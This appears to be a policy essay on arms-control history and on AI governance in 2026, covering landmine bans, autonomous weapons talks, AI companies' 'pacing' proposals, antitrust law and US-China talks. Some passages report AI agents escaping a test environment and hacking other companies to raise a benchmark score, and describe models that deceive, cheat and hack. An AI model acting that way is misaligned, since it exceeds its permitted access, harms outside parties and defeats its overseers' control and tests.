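After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states wanting rules on AI weapons will have to pursue them outside the CCW. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the method that produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Frustrated with the CCW, a group of states began their own talks in 2007. They agreed on the goal before starting, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and let campaign groups take part. Wan and colleagues count 111 states in the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

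The model for those talks was the landmine ban. In 1996 CCW members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited every willing government to sign a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The negotiators could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined the negotiations late, asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that helped defend South Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In the end 122 states signed, and the treaty took effect in 1999 after 40 states had ratified it.

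Membership later passed 160, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas stayed outside. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about 30 countries have cleared all their known minefields. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. They have since risen above 6,000 a year, with the most in Myanmar, which never joined. Casualties fell before 2013 partly because wars ended in Angola and other heavily mined countries, but the treaty also attracted money for clearing mines and made new ones hard to sell.

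The mine ban treaty's effect on states that haven't joined is harder to judge. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, but the treaty may not be the reason, since the country banned their export in 1992, well before the treaty existed. In 2024 it offered mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine was a treaty member. Russia, which also hasn't joined, has laid them across large parts of Ukraine.

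### Why five states left the landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Their governments argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed the threat to them, that mines slow an attacking army, and that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon that Russia used freely.

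No faction forced these governments to withdraw, as the navy forced Japan's government to in 1934. Finland's parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and Poland's lower house did so by an even larger margin. Other members had not cheated either. Finland had always been doubtful and joined only in 2012, later than almost every other country in the European Union. It then destroyed about a million mines.

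The mine ban helped Angola and Cambodia whatever Russia did, because their people were being killed by mines in their own fields. Finland had no such problem, so it gained little from the treaty beyond the satisfaction of supporting it, and giving up mines became much riskier once a Russian attack seemed possible. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, which suggests that the military case for leaving was not overwhelming. However, Norway's border with Russia is much shorter, and it had hosted the final negotiations.

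The exit clause requires six months' notice, and a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. The five therefore had to leave before any fighting began. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The wartime rule makes sense if the aim is to protect civilians when armies are most tempted to lay mines. But it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early, even though the war may never come.

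An escalator clause like the one in the 1930 naval treaty might have kept the five in the ban by letting a member keep a stock of mines for as long as a hostile neighbour outside the ban had one. But many other governments could then have claimed the same exception, and the ban would have been much weaker from the start.

Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. A treaty among willing states is in danger when an outsider threatens particular members, because the remaining members cannot protect them or make the outsider stop.

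### A weak text with the powers or a strong one without them

At the September meeting, Singapore's delegate argued for keeping the military powers involved, saying that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use them did not join. South Korea's delegate made a similar argument. South Africa wants to negotiate at once but also opposes moving the talks, because it fears that separate forums would deepen the divisions between states. Even the UN and the Red Cross, which want a binding treaty, said in August that the November conference "offers the clearest path available", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

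A weak text can be a first step. The 1985 ozone convention was one, and its negotiators added limits within two years, with American support. The experts' report could be another, since it committed Russia and the United States to a description of autonomous weapons that they might otherwise dispute for years. But CCW members have discussed these weapons for twelve years without agreeing on limits, and the American position has hardened.

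The two approaches competed directly in 2011. The United States, supported by Russia, China and India, proposed a CCW protocol banning cluster munitions made before 1980. Its defenders said it would cover states with 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stocks, none of which the 2008 treaty covered. About 50 states, most of them members of the 2008 treaty, feared that the protocol would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. They blocked it, which they could do because the CCW works by consensus. Their decision kept the stronger rule clear but lost a promise to give up millions of old weapons. Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions heavily, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine, so it is hard to show that blocking the protocol was the better choice.

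Wan and colleagues reply that standards tend to spread once they exist, and that because of the 2008 treaty, using cluster munitions now damages the user's reputation. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, offers some support for this. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in a consensus negotiation in March 2013. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States, however, signed in 2013 and renounced its signature in 2019.

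Autonomous weapons are a worse candidate for a ban among willing states than landmines were. Their military value is growing, and Ukraine and Russia are both making their drones more autonomous. Poland and the Baltic states would be unlikely to give up a weapon that may matter more to their defence than the mines they have just reclaimed the right to use. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. The landmine ban has no routine inspections either, but mines in the ground eventually leave evidence.

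A treaty without the major powers could still stop its members from selling autonomous weapons to small armies and militias, and keep their police from using them. These harms grow with the number of users, so each new member helps even if Russia never joins. The prospect of such a treaty may also put pressure on Russia in the Geneva talks. Its delegate said in September that discussing the issue in another forum would be "counterproductive", so a credible plan to leave the talks is one of the few threats that might change Russia's position. The treaty's supporters weakened that threat in November by accepting each new concession. They could restore it by announcing now that they will take the text to the General Assembly if no protocol is ready by the end of 2028. Automated Decision Research counts more than 70 states that were ready by September to negotiate from the experts' draft, up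 from 42 a year earlier, although several of them want to do so only within the CCW.

The same method would achieve much less for frontier AI. Dozens of countries had landmines to destroy, but a compute cap that the United States and China had not accepted would restrain almost nobody unless the signatories included the states that control the supply of chips.

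## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

The talks on military AI made little progress because Russia and the United States would not accept binding limits. In September 2026, some of the companies building the most advanced AI asked for limits, and the American government turned them down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it.

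### From pausing alone to slowing together

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause training, even alone, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

Other developers also backed away from their safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a review of nine AI companies by seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause at specified danger levels. The best grade was a C+, for Anthropic, but several reviewers are well-known critics of the industry,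 so the grades deserve some caution. The changes to the promises are easier to confirm because the companies publish their safety policies.

A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do is choosing restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, so it isn't surprising that these promises did not last. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call instead for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors without much human oversight. A company would make this kind of conditional offer if it wanted restraint as long as others showed it too, as in the assurance game, but also if it expected the others never to agree.

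On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

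They wrote that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

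### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that development should slow down now. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

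Amodei saw little point in a well-known 2023 proposal to pause AI, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them how to prevent such behavior. He thinks an extra year or two for this work would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

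His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | outside experts with "employee-like access" check safety practices, report incidents and assess how models are trained | each company |
| Democratic coordination | common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | companies in democracies, with help from their governments |
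| Global coordination | agreements with authoritarian states, so far as anyone can verify them | the United States, other democracies and China |

The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks in a similar way. This step makes the others possible, because a company that has slowed down needs a way to know whether its rivals have too.

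Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian states by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

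Until China joins, he wrote, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies keep to their present speed:

| American speed | Months until the lead is gone | Total delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| three-quarters of the present speed | 32 | 8 months |
| half | 16 | 8 months |
| complete stop | 8 | 8 months |

The companies can use up their lead over Chinese developers quickly or slowly, but the total delay equals that lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind, so he would need China's agreement or a longer lead. He supports both talks with China and continued restrictions on selling it chips. The delay could turn out longer than the lead, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did.

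*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the timing of the endorsements. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but had not joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed early in the afternoon. Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working out.

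Those details included what would count as a slower pace. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies would have to choose what to measure. They could limit the abilities of new models, the computing power used to develop them, or the share of a company's resources that goes into new models rather than running existing ones. None of the endorsements specified which limit to use.

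### The companies and officials who refused

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, declined to join (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). He held that each company is responsible for the safety of its own models and liable for the harm they do, and that rivals should compete rather than coordinate. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm that it would have to pay for. It works less well for the kind of disaster Amodei described, because the damage could exceed what any developer could pay, and the victims would first have to prove whose agents had caused it. Meta itself was divided. Zhao, its chief scientist, had written when signing the July statement that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress.

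Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, preferred to rely on market forces. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said at the White House later that month. Companies have a market incentive to protect customers, who abandon products that fail them, but much less incentive to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which the agents attacked. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

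Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few firms write the rules. The French developer Mistral had already made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's grades, warning of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Smaller developers have good reason to worry, because a limit on the speed of development would tend to keep companies in their present ranking, and the largest can most easily afford teams of evaluators and lawyers. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would address part of this objection, but it would still leave open who decides which models it covers.

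In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. DuPont also stood to gain from the CFC limits it supported, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. A rule can therefore be good even if it benefits a company that supports it, but the company's interest is a good reason to let someone else write the details.

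David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that slowing down would let adversaries with no such scruples catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competition. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, since a voluntary slowdown would help China as much as a compulsory one. Although the challenge also leaves out the companies' reason for wanting a common rule, which is that any company that slows down alone falls behind, it was a fair way to find out how much they would give up.

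In a series of posts that week, Trump stressed the importance of winning the AI race. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering", which seemed to confirm that China would not slow down. Singer thought the ministry was mostly reacting to the prospect of American containment, and that China might change its position once its own companies saw dangerous behaviour in their models.

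Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, warned that if even one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain. That is true of a danger that a single system could cause, unless the developer that refused is so far behind that the others still gain time by slowing down.

### Why a slowdown may be illegal

American competition law forbids the kind of promise that would solve the companies' dilemma. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree to produce less, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good, because it has the same effect as fixing prices. Rival developers who agreed to improve their models more slowly would risk the same treatment.

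The companies could not count on safety as an antitrust defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 and held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous in a particular industry. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, since companies can also conspire to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled the case.

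Companies may still legally slow down if each decides to independently, and they may jointly ask the government for regulation, so neither the staff statement nor Amodei's essay was likely to be illegal in itself. The legal risk begins when companies promise one another to keep to a limit.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers filed an antitrust complaint in San Francisco against four AI companies. According to Constantin, they alleged that the call for pacing was a self-interested agreement among competitors to hold back improvements to their products. Meta and Microsoft, which had not publicly accepted Amodei's proposal, were not among the defendants. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the same day that he considered the industry's new concern for safety responsible rather than self-interested.

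The case looks weak on the public evidence, because the consumers have to prove an agreement, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis had only endorsed an opinion, without promising any specific action. If the companies did agree to limit their speed, the next plaintiffs would have much better evidence, and companies that lose such a case pay three times the damage. Companies that join a slowdown therefore take on a legal risk that holdouts avoid. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions instead penalized states that stayed outside the treaty.

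Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. An antitrust exemption from Congress would give companies the surest protection. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, but consumers could still sue. ABC News reports that Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Each company can admit evaluators on its own, but a shared speed limit would require companies to coordinate, which could expose them to antitrust suits.

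The Trump administration did not help. Leicht wrote in mid-September that the government would have to remove the legal barriers and then make the agreed limits compulsory so that no company could defect. Trump had indicated he was not interested, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some lawyers and commentators thought Trump could even use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

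The government could also have slowed the companies down itself, without any agreement among them. It had already done so on a small scale. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 it used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders covered single models and followed few published rules, but they show that an administration hostile to pacing was willing to delay a release when it saw a threat to national security.

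### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, not including Microsoft, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

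The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do, especially with computer attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

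The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It differs from Amodei's plan in several ways:

| | Amodei's essay | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | evaluators with continuous access, like employees | independent auditors or evaluators |
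| Speed of development | limits agreed among companies | no limit |
| Legal force | governments should require evaluators at every frontier developer | voluntary |
| China | an agreement if possible | not covered |

The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Zuckerberg had given nearly the same reason for refusing to coordinate two weeks earlier, so he gave up very little by signing. At the White House he spoke of needing to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Meta and Nvidia, which had both rejected pacing, joined the accord because it left pacing out. The accord is a small example of the "broad but shallow"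 agreement that Barrett describes.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair. Regular audits would be an improvement for a company that had none, and the meetings could eventually produce common standards. But an auditor who found a serious fault could only report it, because the accord gives no outsider the power to make the company act.

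### What the companies had done by December

The promise to work with outside evaluators was the easiest to keep. Amodei reported in his second essay that Anthropic had begun doing so by the end of November. Altman had called the idea "great" in September and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not meet the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Altman postponed selling OpenAI's shares to the public, saying that the company first had to be able to "make confident safety decisions". On the day of the accord, however, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its agents began attacking other companies.

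The companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the shelved model, later that month. Fable 5.2 set a record on an index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI, whose November newsletter put it ahead of the earlier trend. Both companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, so the releases do not prove that anyone broke a promise. A broken promise would be hard to prove in any case, because the four leaders never said how much slower they meant to go.

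On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had dropped in February. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Unusually, some signatories want AI to develop faster.

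Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He argued that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices because they compete with it for staff, customers and good publicity. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI's promise to copy the evaluators supports his argument, but several companies weakened their promises to pause, including the one that was supposed to set the example.

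Amodei still rejected a complete pause, which he thought impossible and also undesirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic would also take two steps alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

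Anthropic had now partly accepted Sacks's challenge. The proposed law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic chose for itself. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, which suggests investors did not expect these steps to cost the company much.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait inadequate. He had earlier compared pacing to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the lower speed to 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI might need six more generations of self-improvement to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, and probably less, because researchers could keep working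 with the previous model during each wait.

The waits in the proposed law would add between 360 and 540 days over the same six generations, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei asked for in September. But if the law bound only American companies, it would delay them by more than their current lead over China, and under Amodei's own rule, democracies cannot slow down that much alone.

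## The United States and China: rival forums and direct talks

An AI slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead over China would need China's agreement. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a statement that warned the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the British hosts kept China out of some of the second day's talks, where governments and companies discussed testing new models.

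### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Bletchley began a series of summits on civilian AI, each of which produced a voluntary statement:

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 | no | yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | nearly 90 | yes | yes |

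The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned against heavy regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian states. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and left out the harder questions of national security.

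A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed a text that listed voluntary projects and committed nobody to anything. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Earlier that month, the United States and China had declined to endorse the more specific principles on military AI at A Coruña. The summits gained signatories, but by 2026 their texts no longer included much that a major power might refuse.

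### Rival organisations

Governments have also set up more permanent bodies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe three of them:

| | Members | United States | China | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | all 193 UN members | takes part at working level | takes part | discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | outside | founder | sharing technology, shaping rules |
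| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | founder | outside | secure supplies of chips and minerals |

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the American government published a plan to win the AI race. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. Pax Silica brings together most of the governments that could withhold advanced chips from a country outside the group, although they joined to secure their supplies and promote growth.

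The UN held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. A panel of 40 scientists reported that by the time evidence of AI's dangers is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought that would politicise its work. Only the United States and Paraguay had voted against appointing the panel. The Dialogue has a mandate for just one more session, in New York in May 2027.

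A government that can choose among several forums may pick the one with the weakest rules, a practice political scientists call forum shopping. Governments have little reason to do this so far, because none of these forums imposes safety duties and a country can join more than one. India, for example, joined Pax Silica the same week it hosted the New Delhi summit.

The risk would grow if one organisation made safety tests a condition of getting chips or models, because a rival could then attract members by offering similar benefits without the tests. When the UN consulted governments and other groups before the Geneva meeting, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most of the other groups put safety first. An organisation that wants governments to join therefore has reason to offer them technology with few conditions.

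Lax rules in most of these countries would matter little for frontier models, though, unless a developer built a large data centre there. The bigger problem is that the United States and China each stay out of the organisation the other leads, so any limits on frontier models will probably have to come from direct talks between the two.

### What the two leaders agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The United States sent technical experts and China mostly sent diplomats, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, each side already wanted this restraint for its own reasons, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Such an agreement doesn't need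 inspectors, but it also does little to change either country's behavior.

President Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026 and met him again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The main results on AI come from separate accounts by each side:

| Meeting | Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | White House fact sheet |
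| Washington | a channel for communicating about AI incidents | White House fact sheet |
| Shenzhen | AI should always remain under human control | China's written account, as Xi's position |
| Shenzhen | humans should take part in military decisions made with AI | a television interview with the American treasury secretary |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which also mentions an agreement to use Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China does not seem to have adopted it. In its written account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence". The choice of word is trivial, but it shows how one government may claim more agreement in its summary of a meeting than the other would accept.

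The incident channel could help if, for example, AI agents based in one country attacked computers in the other, and the victim's government had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the two sides had not said which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. China's account of the November meeting mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue. Both that account and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

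Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it, one in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another in which AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version could allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small attack. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains either version. In Geneva that week, American diplomats were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

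In Shenzhen, Trump also warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders left their dispute over chips unresolved. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

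### Divisions in Washington and Beijing

American officials disagree about how far to restrict chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee the next month that the sales would help China modernise its armed forces. The committee then voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have also differed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played down their differences after the Shenzhen meeting.

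Few people in Washington argue for the kind of slowdown Amodei proposed, but in September *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged both governments to discuss pacing. Trump can hold talks without Congress, but a treaty would need the Senate's approval, and a law against selling chips to China would take away one of the main things he could offer in return for restraint. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip limits and shifting politics in Washington among the strains on the relationship.

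Chinese officials do not debate the subject as openly, but their statements vary. Two months after the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay may reflect real worry among party leaders, but a warning about global dangers also supports China's case for a new global organisation.

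Chinese companies have their own interests. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would benefit from more American chips, while Huawei, which makes competing chips, benefits from the restrictions. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own industry. An American offer of chips in exchange for limits on AI might therefore appeal more to Chinese developers than to the officials who have to approve it.

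### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead in AI depend on whether they compare models or computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Such comparisons use public models, and leading American developers have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be larger.

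The gap in computing power is much wider. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to the UN's scientific panel (cited by Tanner and colleagues). Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. These figures could understate what Chinese companies can use, because some owners keep their machines secret and some Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

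The United States has five times as much computing power as China, but its models are only months ahead, partly because Chinese developers learn from what others have already done. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) says that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. Computing power may matter more in a race than the current gap in models suggests. A country with five times as many chips can run more experiments and more automated researchers, which would be a great advantage if AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI.

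### Would a limit help the United States or China?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argue that China would use an AI treaty to catch up. They think China would cheat while American courts made American companies obey. They also argue that China, because it is behind, would benefit from slowing everyone else while it secretly sped up. They say the United States should instead develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

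Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, sees the opposite problem. He expects China to reject a pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place, so he wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees. Salib and Dodge and Hochberg could each be right about a different kind of limit. Suppose that China is eight months behind and that nobody cheats:

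- If both countries stop at the level that American developers have reached today, China gets there in eight months and the American lead disappears.
- If both countries halve their speed, China never catches up, and the distance it used to cover in eight months now takes sixteen.

A fixed ceiling, such as a compute cap, therefore favours the country that is behind. The fear that China would gain from a treaty even without cheating applies to this kind of limit, but not to an equal speed limit of the kind Amodei proposed. China has more reason to refuse a speed limit because it favours the leader.

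### Would China cheat?

Martin and Kelly's claim that mutual restraint is rational for both countries depends on what each could gain by cheating and how likely the other is to notice. Coe and Vaynman's condition for compliance, used earlier for arms inspections, brings these together. In that example, a secret programme costs 1 and the deal is worth at most 10 to the cheat. The table shows how likely detection has to be in each period to keep a state from cheating, for different gains and different chances that the secret programme succeeds:

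| Chance that a secret programme succeeds | Gain from success is 20 | Gain from success is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no detection needed | 22% |
| 20% | 13% | 63% |
| 30% | 29% | no deal possible |

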